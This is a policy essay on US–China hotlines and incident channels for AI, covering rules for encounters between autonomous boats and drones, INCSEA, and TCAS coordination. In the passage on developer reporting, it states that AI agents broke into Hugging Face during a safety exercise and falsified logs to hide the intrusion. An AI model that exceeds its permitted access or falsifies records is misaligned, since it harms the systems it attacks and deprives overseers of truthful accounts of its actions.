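The American and Soviet operators had practice because they exchanged messages every hour. The Chinese and American defence ministries use their line mainly when relations allow, so the people who answer the first serious call in a crisis may never have taken a call on it before. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise say in the subtitle of *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Daily messages about routine matters would also make both sides more reluctant to suspend the line, since they would lose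 something they rely on. After Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

A duty officer should at least have the authority to confirm receipt, say that an inquiry has begun and ask a question without waiting for a minister. Messages must then reach whoever is about to act. If B's foreign ministry learns that a boat has lost navigation but B's controller does not, B's boats will still fire. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia beforehand, but the notice never reached the crews of the Russian warning radars, who took the rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase.

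Authentication is harder than it was when hotlines used paper tape, because software can now imitate a leader's voice and face well enough to make a call poor proof of who is speaking. This is a new reason to prefer text with a cryptographic signature. The signature proves where a message came from, but the government that sent it may still be lying.

The table sets the main channels side by side.

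| Channel | Who handles it | Form of message | What calls for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington link (1963) | Operators on duty at all hours, for the two leaders | Free text | The leaders' judgement and, since 1971, listed nuclear incidents |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Duty officers in one ministry on each side | Fixed formats | Listed events, such as a missile launch |
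| US–China defence line (2008) | Defence ministries | Voice | A request that the other side may refuse |
| US–China AI incident channel (2026) | Not announced | Not announced | "Serious" incidents, without a definition |

### The AI incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, judged that the two sides had expected different conversations.

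President Biden and President Xi Jinping made more progress that November, on a narrower subject. According to the White House, both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not restrict either side's use of AI in early warning, planning or advice to the person who decides. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by The Straits Times, called it an important point of convergence, but saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

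Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry later confirmed they had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session, which took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

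*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the U.S. and Chinese governments published. Both texts describe, in almost the same words, an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it, and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council promised it "in" November.

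The difference in name could matter if the two terms don't mean the same thing. An official who takes "super intelligence" literally would report a misbehaving frontier model but ignore a patrol boat whose simple firing rule had gone wrong, even though the boat could kill people and start a crisis. On a strict reading, the boat's rule might not count as AI either.

The published texts also leave out nearly everything that made the older channels work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at once that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do.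 The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of the response, one side may interpret a technical event as an attack.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports thresholds suggested by specialists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a notice should be sent when an autonomous agent breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more messages than Chan's, which would help keep the operators in practice but could reveal weaknesses to a rival.

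A government can only report an incident it knows about, and most advanced models belong to companies. Triolo therefore thinks that both countries first need rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents to their own governments. In July 2026, for example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, the US government could have truthfully denied any knowledge of it for a week.

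Trump has also set a political limit on what can be shared. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he wanted no exchange that might help China catch up, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Incident notices could still work within this limit because they need little technical detail. But a notice with no detail is hard to believe, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

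In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the American aims more fully. He described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes that phrase from the speech. China's public summary of the dialogue listed no such topics.

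On 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had confirmed the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were still preparing it within the trade talks. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, and it is unclear from public reports whether the session took place on that date. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri had urged the negotiators to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could prevent some incidents, but they would not give duty officers a procedure for handling one.

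### The military talks and the Shenzhen understanding

The defence ministries hold separate talks. China announced after the September summit that the two militaries would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication and prevention. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), this was its fourth meeting. UA.News calls it the first, probably because it was the first since the announcement. The Pentagon said the group discussed additional channels and faster ways of exchanging information, but gave no specifics. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the memorandum was still unfinished at the beginning of December and that differences within the American administration had slowed it.

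An incident between autonomous boats could fall outside both sets of talks. Treasury and trade officials run the AI dialogue, and its examples come from commercial models. The military talks concern crises between armed forces, but neither government has publicly tied them to autonomous weapons. An officer who needs to report that a boat is out of control should know in advance which channel to use.

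Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

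The two versions would give different results in the strait. If B's controller fires at the half-mile line on its own, it makes a military decision, which the first version seems to forbid. One sinking is hardly a major operation, so the second version allows it. Even the first version is loose, because a commander who set the half-mile rule months earlier could claim to have been involved. All three arrangements (approval, veto and delegation) could pass on a generous reading.

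No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement that Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes alongside Bessent's words. The Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting contains the same general idea but no specific limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

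Bessent was probably reporting something the leaders said, since Xi's words are compatible with his. But only one side has described their understanding as a rule for military operations, and only on television. The 2024 nuclear statement was brief, but it appeared in a published White House account and named the decision it covered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding. An opponent deciding whether to hold fire could not yet rely on this understanding.

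### Proposals for a line on military AI

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published the most developed proposals shortly before the September summit. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

Sisson proposes that each government let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command and communications or strategically important infrastructure. Her reason is that an autonomous system may malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the attack. If each side kept this rule and believed the other did too, the victim would at least know that an attack by software on its nuclear network was either an accident or a grave and deliberate act.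 The rule would not help the victim tell which, so Sisson also wants both leaders to be told of such incidents quickly.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because governments can otherwise use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. Even a single official can be inconsistent, as Bessent was when he gave two versions of the Shenzhen understanding in one interview.

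Finally, Jiang wants a military hotline reserved for AI incidents. Either government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" may be the most useful message in the first half-hour, because a duty officer can send it before anyone knows the cause. But a government that had attacked on purpose could also send it to gain time, so the recipient should rely on it only briefly and look for a visible step that supports it, such as the withdrawal of the other boats.

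Neither government has endorsed these proposals, and the two organise their work on AI differently. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the department responsible for nuclear weapons and arms control, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies divide the subject among them, so a Chinese official with a question about a military AI incident would have no obvious American counterpart.

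The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project is meant to give leaders a global crisis network that survives damage. As the institute has described it, leaders of several nuclear states would exchange short messages on simple devices, over more than one kind of network, with hardware and software that every participant could inspect. Open designs address an old worry that hotline equipment might let a rival spy on the leadership. The project would improve the chance that a message gets through when satellites or cables fail, but it would not have helped in February 2023, when the telephones worked and the Chinese side declined to talk.

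In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) defends modest steps of this kind. She judges the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which need only reduce secrecy and make it easier to talk, and so lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She does not consider it arms control, because it restrains no technology, leaves the balance of power unchanged and has no means of verification or enforcement. Both governments have an interest in lowering the risk of escalation. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, and both countries worry about AI's part in nuclear decisions.

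Her standard is right for a line between opponents who intend to remain opponents, and it does not fault the agreement for failing to achieve disarmament. The agreement can still fail to meet it. A confidence-building measure has to make some behaviour predictable, and neither government can predict when the other will call until they publish, or at least exchange, their triggers.

### Whether a line between people is too slow

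Critics can argue that any such line would be too slow, since no ministry could report the fault in A's boat within the three minutes before B's boats fire. Jiang himself warns that automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. If a defensive program responds to suspicious activity, the other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understands what happened.

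The objection is sound for the first shot but much weaker for what comes next. Suppose B's boats have sunk A's intruding boat, and A's government intends to respond by striking B's coastal radar six hours later. A needs perhaps 20 minutes to confirm the loss and an hour to learn from the boat's last data that its receiver had failed. B needs half an hour to establish that its boats fired under a standing rule and that no other operation is under way. If each side takes another half-hour to approve and translate a message, both explanations can arrive within two hours. That leaves A's leaders four hours in which to cancel the strike, whereas Trump called off the 2019 strike on Iran with less than an hour left.

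The line can therefore stop the second round if the pause before that round is longer than the time needed to find out what happened and report it. Staff, practice and fixed formats make reporting faster. Governments can also lengthen the pause by requiring humans to decide on retaliation for a lost machine and promising not to order it for a set number of hours. A fixed radar station will still be there the next day, so waiting often does little harm. Waiting is riskier if A fears that B will use those hours to strike again, and a government with exposed forces may refuse to make any promise.

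Cyber defence leaves the least time for governments to use a hotline. Two opposing programs may have responded to each other many times before a person on either side reads the first alert, and by then the exchange may be over. But the governments would still have to decide whether to answer damage to computers with missiles. If the exchange began with a fault and the program is now switched off, an official may be able to tell the other side so before it decides.

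## Rules for encounters and their extension to uncrewed systems

A call between capitals would come too late to prevent the first shot in the strait, so any safeguard must be in place before the boats meet. Navies had a similar problem in the 1960s. When an opposing destroyer crossed his bow, a captain had a minute or two to judge what it was doing and no time to ask his government. The American and Soviet navies addressed much of this problem by agreeing on a short list of rules that a captain could follow on his own. Most proposals for uncrewed craft start from that list.

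### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

The U.S. and Soviet navies met more often in the 1960s because the Soviet fleet was growing and the Vietnam War brought American ships closer to it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. Ships bumped each other, and the Federation of American Scientists describes threatening movements by ships and aircraft on both sides. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. U.S. Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet navy commander Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement, known as INCSEA, in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

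INCSEA requires both navies to obey the international collision regulations, which determine who gives way at sea. It also adds rules for spying and intimidation, which those regulations barely cover. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) states that a ship watching the other navy must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ships it watches. Neither navy may manoeuvre in a way that hinders the other's formations. Each must also give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile firings.

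The agreement also bans gestures that look like the start of an attack. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, lists them. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, or launch objects or flares that endanger it. They may not shine searchlights into a bridge or cockpit, use lasers harmfully, or deliberately interfere with communications. Banning mock attacks makes a real one easier to recognise, because a captain who sees a gun turn towards his ship no longer has to allow for the possibility that the other crew is only posturing.

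In 1974 the two countries adopted a table of special signals for messages between ships. Each signal is a short group of letters and numbers with a fixed meaning. For example, "IR1" means that the sender is doing oceanographic work. The sender puts "YV1" first to show that what follows comes from this table and not from the ordinary international code. Crews can send the groups by flag, flashing light, Morse or voice. By radio, they call "Russian warship" or "U.S. warship" on a common channel, so neither crew needs to know the other ship's name.

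When a crew thinks the other side has broken the rules, it reports the incident at once, and the U.S. Navy can raise it with the Russian naval attaché within days. The Navy tells its officers not to describe these exchanges as diplomatic protests. A full report follows within 15 working days, with a timeline, a chart and preferably video, which the Navy's instruction describes as "by far the most convincing evidence". Close-up pictures taken for intelligence are much less useful because they don't show how the two ships were moving relative to each other. Delegations from both navies review the year's cases at an annual meeting.

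### What the reviews achieved

The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that after two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review existed to deal with violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim the accord was broken and needed renegotiation. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

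In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed how their fighters joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman had an interest in praising an arrangement his own department ran, but he linked particular complaints to particular changes at a time when relations between the governments were poor.

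*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, draws on a 1985 study by Sean Lynn-Jones and concludes that INCSEA reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. The general thaw of the 1970s may explain some of the early improvement, but it can't explain why the reviews kept working after it ended.

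In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* in the Black Sea. CNAS cites this "shouldering" as an example of states breaking agreements like INCSEA, but it is better evidence of a gap in the rules, because INCSEA applies only outside territorial waters. The American ships were in Soviet territorial waters, claiming a right of innocent passage.

The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. American and Russian officers still held their annual consultation in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

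### Later agreements on land, in the air and in the Pacific

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement, on dangerous military activities, in June 1989 to include land and territorial waters as well. Its text, which the United Nations published as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers four situations: accidental entry into the other's territory, harmful use of lasers, interference with command networks, and hampering the other side in a "Special Caution Area", a region both have agreed to treat as sensitive. A force that strays across a border must keep trying to make contact, and must then leave or go to a named place, as the other side instructs.

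China has no equivalent treaty with the United States, but both take part in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures that navies of the western Pacific adopted in 2014. The two defence ministries also signed rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters that year, drawing on CUES, and added rules for meetings between aircraft in 2015. An analyst quoted by Marine Link, a shipping news site, pointed out that the agreement sets no consequence for breaking it. Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to American ones, including in September 2018 and June 2023.

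Rules for encounters may limit the damage from a clash even when they are broken. India and China had agreed not to use firearms along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they killed each other with fists and clubs. CNAS thinks more soldiers would have died if they had used guns. It also reports that both sides have since regularly violated their border agreements, so the restraint may not last.

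### Where the rules assume a crew

The *Convention on the High Seas* (1958) defines a warship as a vessel under a commissioned officer, with a crew under naval discipline. INCSEA repeats much of this wording. An uncrewed patrol boat does not meet the crew requirement, and its commanding officer, if it has one, may be ashore. On a strict reading, it is not a warship, so rules that protect or restrain warships do not apply to it.

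In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who also wrote that year's CNAS report, finds the same gap in CUES and in the US–China rules of 2014. Under the US–China rules, commanders should not shine lights at a bridge or lasers at personnel, but the rules don't cover blinding an uncrewed vessel's cameras or jamming its control link. Ships are expected to talk over radio frequencies that an uncrewed craft may not be able to use. Neither side may board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but this protects an uncrewed boat only if it counts as a military vessel.

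INCSEA requires ships to remain "well clear" of each other, and a captain knows roughly what this means for a given ship in a given sea. A software controller needs a specific distance. If A's engineers choose 500 metres and B's choose 1,500, B's software will classify A's boat as reckless even when it keeps the distance A's engineers chose.

The 1989 agreement comes closest to covering uncrewed craft. It defines aircraft as "any military aircraft" other than spacecraft, without mentioning a pilot. It also bans interference with command networks, including the systems that control "personnel and equipment", which seems broad enough to cover a drone's data link, provided the interference could cause harm or damage. But its procedures assign every duty to people. Personnel must notice the problem, make contact and follow instructions, and a "commander" must be an individual. A drone that strays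 over a border because its link has failed cannot do any of this, and its operator may not know where it is.

### The MQ-9 over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to the United States, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States then published video from the drone's camera.

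Shugart argues that the fighters' behaviour would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. INCSEA defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, so the Russian pilots could harass the drone without violating the agreement. The 1989 agreement does cover drones, but dumping fuel over international waters falls under one of its four situations only if both governments have designated the area a Special Caution Area.

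CNAS doubts that any such measure would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break a rule can do so. CNAS is right about that day, but INCSEA reduced mock attacks and close passes, which were also mostly deliberate, by making navies answer for them at the next review. Extending INCSEA to drones would have put the MQ-9 video before such a review, though with Russia at war in Ukraine, that review might have changed little in 2023.

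### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They point to a naval precedent. For centuries before radio, captains at sea were out of their governments' reach, and prize law governed which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat captured crews. The agreement would set similar rules for how autonomous craft behave in encounters, mostly in the air and at sea. It could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and for consultation between the two militaries, perhaps through a hotline.

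The best rules, in their view, are ones that a state harms itself by breaking. An army that kills prisoners, for instance, gives its enemy a reason to fight to the death. They also suggest that a state could start alone by announcing that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on first. If both sides adopt and keep this "shoot-second" rule, neither side's machines will start the shooting. Uncrewed craft make the rule easier to accept, because the side that takes the first hit loses a machine and no crew. The rule does not suit B's half-mile line very well, though, because a boat full of explosives, like those Ukraine has used against Russian warships, does its damage without firing a shot.

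In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) puts more weight on what happens after an accident. She wants a framework that sets out what both governments should do next and gives them ways out of a confrontation, and she thinks states should agree on it while military AI is still developing. INCSEA's reports and reviews would be a good model for this half of the agreement.

The 2024 CNAS report is the most detailed proposal and advises moving in stages. The United States, together with allies such as Japan and Australia, would first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed craft. It would then negotiate small amendments with China, and only later seek a fuller agreement that includes radio frequencies for talking to uncrewed craft and bans on blinding their navigation sensors and putting nuclear weapons aboard. Either side could suspend everything except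 the nuclear ban at any time. This clause weakens the agreement, but a government that invokes it at least warns its opponent that its craft may behave differently.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested the ideas in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which experts play out a crisis. Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, reports that participants favoured adopting the rules even if China refused them or agreed and then cheated. They expected less of the rules in a full-blown crisis, when both sides might set them aside because attacking a machine applies pressure without killing anyone. Little other work of this kind exists. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the $100,000 grant behind the CNAS project and quotes a participant who believed that a one-day workshop had involved more hours of work than everyone had previously spent on the subject.

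Ioana Puscas's studies for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) since 2022 consider confidence-building measures for military AI in general, including exchanges about policy and testing, rather than rules for encounters between two craft.

The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia but not China, last revised the Vienna Document in 2011. It requires them to give 42 days' notice of land exercises above certain sizes, such as 9,000 troops, and to answer within 48 hours when another member asks about unusual military activity. They also promise to help clarify hazardous incidents. An exercise with thousands of drones might involve too few soldiers to reach the threshold, so the OSCE would need to count uncrewed systems separately. The harder problem is that members ignore the questions. Russia did not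 answer when Ukraine used the procedure in February 2022 to ask about the Russian forces near Ukraine's border.

### What each measure discloses and how a side could cheat

| Measure | What it discloses | What it helps prevent | How a side could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | That nobody is aboard, or that software is in control | Waiting for an answer from an empty bridge; overestimating the lives at stake | Mark a remotely piloted craft as autonomous, then blame the software for an ordered attack |
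| Geographic limits | Where a state will not send certain craft | Chance meetings in the most sensitive places | Enter and claim a navigation fault |
| Notice of tests | Place, dates and type of craft | Mistaking a test for an attack | Hide a real operation inside an announced test |
| Standard signals | What a craft is doing, or that it is out of control | Shots at a craft that has only broken down | Show the fault signal during an attack |
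| Rules on approach and recovery | Minimum distances, and who may pick up a disabled craft | Collisions and quarrels over wreckage | Probe at the edge of the limit, or "rescue" a craft to study it |

The two CNAS reports differ most on marking. Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft is, much as a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles beneath it. But missiles are either present or not, whereas a level of autonomy is hard to define and can change with the craft's mode. Horowitz and Scharre recognise this, and note that even trained operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. The 2024 report lists remote or autonomous control among the things an opponent can't readily check. Ukrainian drones that switch to autonomous control when jamming cuts their link show why, since a mark that was accurate at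 launch may be false a second after the opponent starts jamming. A mark that means only "uncrewed" gives less information but stays accurate for longer.

Areas closed to autonomous craft are easy to monitor but hard to agree on, because the most dangerous places are often those that both states claim. A state that keeps its boats out may seem to give up its claim. Shugart therefore expects no permanent zones between the United States and China. He suggests instead that during a crisis, either military could announce an area where its uncrewed craft will operate unarmed. An opponent can check this from outside only if any weapons on the craft would be visible.

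INCSEA's notice of hazardous activity would need few changes to cover tests of autonomous craft. A notice can give a place and dates without revealing anything about the software. A state could abuse the practice by announcing tests so often, and over such large areas, that it closes disputed waters to everyone else. Limits on the area and duration each notice can cover would help.

Recovering another country's uncrewed craft has already caused trouble. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. The 2014 rules against salvage did not clearly cover this case. A better rule could let the finder tow a drifting craft out of danger, forbid opening it, and set a time and place for its return.

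### The rules in the strait

The collision regulations already contain a signal for A's runaway boat. A vessel that can't manoeuvre as the rules require, because of some exceptional circumstance, shows two red lights one above the other at night, or two black balls by day. Such a vessel is called "not under command", and other powered vessels must keep out of its way. To use the signal, both states would have to program their controllers to show, recognise and obey it.

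A and B could add a rule that an uncrewed boat must slow to 5 knots if it loses track of its position. If slowing down takes half a minute, the boat covers a quarter of a mile in that time, then takes another 15 minutes to travel the remaining mile and a quarter to B's half-mile line. This gives an officer of B more than 15 minutes instead of three. The rule still works when satellite navigation fails, because the boat can reduce its engine speed without it.

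If the fault has also locked the throttle, the boat arrives at 30 knots with its lights on, and an attacker could look the same. The duty to keep clear helps B tell them apart. Suppose B's boats recognise the lights after one minute, when the intruder is a mile and a half away, and run at 30 knots at right angles to its course. If the intruder holds its course, it comes no closer to them than about one mile and doesn't cross the line. An attacker has to turn to follow them, and B's controller can see the turn. B can therefore hold fire without relying on the lights, as long as its boats have room to move. A pier or an anchored ship can't move out of the way, and B would also need some assurance that giving way does not weaken its claim to the strait.

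A could still use its signal to cover an attack with missiles fired from beyond the half-mile line. This would surprise B once, but B would then ignore the lights on A's boats that really had broken down. A would usually lose more than it gained. The deception may look more worthwhile on the eve of a war, when A no longer expects to need B to honour the signal. Horowitz and Scharre give a similar warning from the First World War. Under the old prize rules, a submarine was expected to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack, and Germany turned to sinking ships without warning.

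Once the boat stops, B will want to examine the wreck, and A may have programmed the boat to erase its memory to protect its software. Erasing the memory would also destroy the best evidence that the boat lost navigation. A could keep a separate record of position, speed, rudder and signals that reveals little about how the controller makes decisions, and show that record at the next review.

### Whether rules can bind software that nobody can see

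Horowitz and Scharre argue that rules of this kind govern outward behaviour, which rivals can watch even though they can't inspect each other's code. B doesn't need to know how A's boat decides to keep 1,000 metres away if the boat does so every day for a year. The 2024 CNAS report builds on this by sorting what rivals might agree on. An opponent can check position, speed, markings, lights and routine conduct, and can compare a broadcast with its own radar.

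The answer covers only routine behaviour. CNAS lists a craft's rules for emergencies, such as whether it shoots when something comes too close, among the things an opponent can't verify. B learns nothing about these rules by watching A's craft pass at a safe distance for a year. B might try to find out by sending a boat at A's group to see how it reacts, which CNAS calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". A ban on close approaches makes such tests easier to condemn. B will still have to trust A, or rely on A's reasons to keep its word, about the part of the controller that matters most in a crisis.

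A second worry is that marking a craft as uncrewed invites attack or capture. Lin-Greenberg's wargames lend this some support, because if governments respond mildly to the loss of a machine, an attacker could use the mark to pick targets likely to draw a mild response. However, rivals can usually already tell that a craft is uncrewed. The Russian pilots knew that the MQ-9 had no cockpit, and the Chinese sailors knew that nobody was inside the glider. The mark would matter more for vessels that can sail with or without a crew, and their owners have the strongest reason to refuse it. For other uncrewed craft, a better defence than concealment is a rule that treats ramming or seizing them as a violation, just as it would be for crewed craft.

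States may also prefer to leave their rivals uncertain. The Chinese objection that hotlines embolden American forces applies to encounter rules too, and Shugart believes that Chinese officials deliberately make operating near their coast seem riskier. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which argues against a Chinese version of INCSEA, adds that many encounters at sea involve coastguard ships, fishing boats and other civilian vessels that such a treaty would not cover. A state could also keep uncrewed boats outside the treaty by giving them to its coastguard or a contractor.

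Governments can keep some ambiguity and still have rules. The American and Soviet navies never told each other what they would do if war came, and INCSEA did not require them to. A and B could likewise agree on lights, distances and the return of wrecks while saying nothing about how they would answer an attack. There is some Chinese interest in such rules. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used INCSEA as his example. This argument is weaker for a government that wants routine encounters to be frightening. Moscow gave up much of that kind of pressure in 1972, when it had a large ocean-going fleet that American ships could harass in return. China's growing fleet may in time give it a similar reason to do the same.

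### Progress by 2026

No two governments are publicly known to have signed an agreement on encounters between autonomous craft. The UN General Assembly passed another resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, with the United States and Russia among the few states that voted against it. The resolution and the expert talks it supports in Geneva concern which weapons should be lawful and how much control people must keep over them. A ban on some weapons would not set rules for encounters between those that remain lawful.

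Civil shipping is closer to having rules. In early 2024 CNAS reported that the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028. The agency later postponed them to 2026 and 2032. Its code is for merchant ships, but military software designers could borrow its answers to practical questions they also face, such as who counts as the master of an uncrewed ship and how the ship keeps a lookout.

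The American and Chinese defence ministries are negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication that could bring quicker results. A single added sentence could extend the 2014 rules to uncrewed vessels and aircraft, but neither ministry has publicly proposed one.

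## Protocols that let machines under different owners coordinate

Lights and agreed distances need no exchange of data, but two boats that each try to avoid the other may still turn the same way. Airliners solve this problem by having their computers exchange a few short messages to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. The computers belong to different airlines, often from countries on bad terms, and have done this in regular service since 1990. Satellite operators, some of them rivals, have the same problem but have solved much less of it.

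### How two airliners choose opposite directions

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, decided to develop it in 1981, and Congress made it compulsory for larger airliners in American airspace after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. Engineers in the 1950s had tried to build a device that needed no help from the other aircraft, but this proved impractical, largely because two aircraft need a reliable link to be sure of moving in opposite directions.

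Suppose two airliners fly towards each other at the same height and close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. The system works in six steps:

1. *Detection.* Each aircraft has a transponder, a radio that answers radar queries and broadcasts the aircraft's unique address once a second. The other aircraft's TCAS unit picks up the address and sends a query to it. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude.
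2. *Warning.* The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Above 20,000 feet it alerts the pilots at 48 seconds, when these two aircraft are 12 miles apart. At 35 seconds, or just under nine miles, it tells them what to do.
3. *Choice.* The unit projects both a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds, and picks the one that leaves more height between the aircraft. Where it can, it avoids a path that crosses the other's altitude.
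4. *Exchange.* The unit sends its choice as a restriction on the other aircraft. If it has chosen to climb, its message limits the other to descending. It repeats the message every second until the danger has passed, and the other unit must obey any restriction it receives before it makes its own choice.
5. *Tie-break.* Usually one unit detects the danger slightly earlier and chooses first. If both choose at the same moment and both pick a climb, the aircraft with the higher address reverses.
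6. *Correction.* If the encounter changes, the aircraft with the lower address may reverse its choice, and the other must then reverse too. This can happen only once per encounter, so the two can't keep switching.

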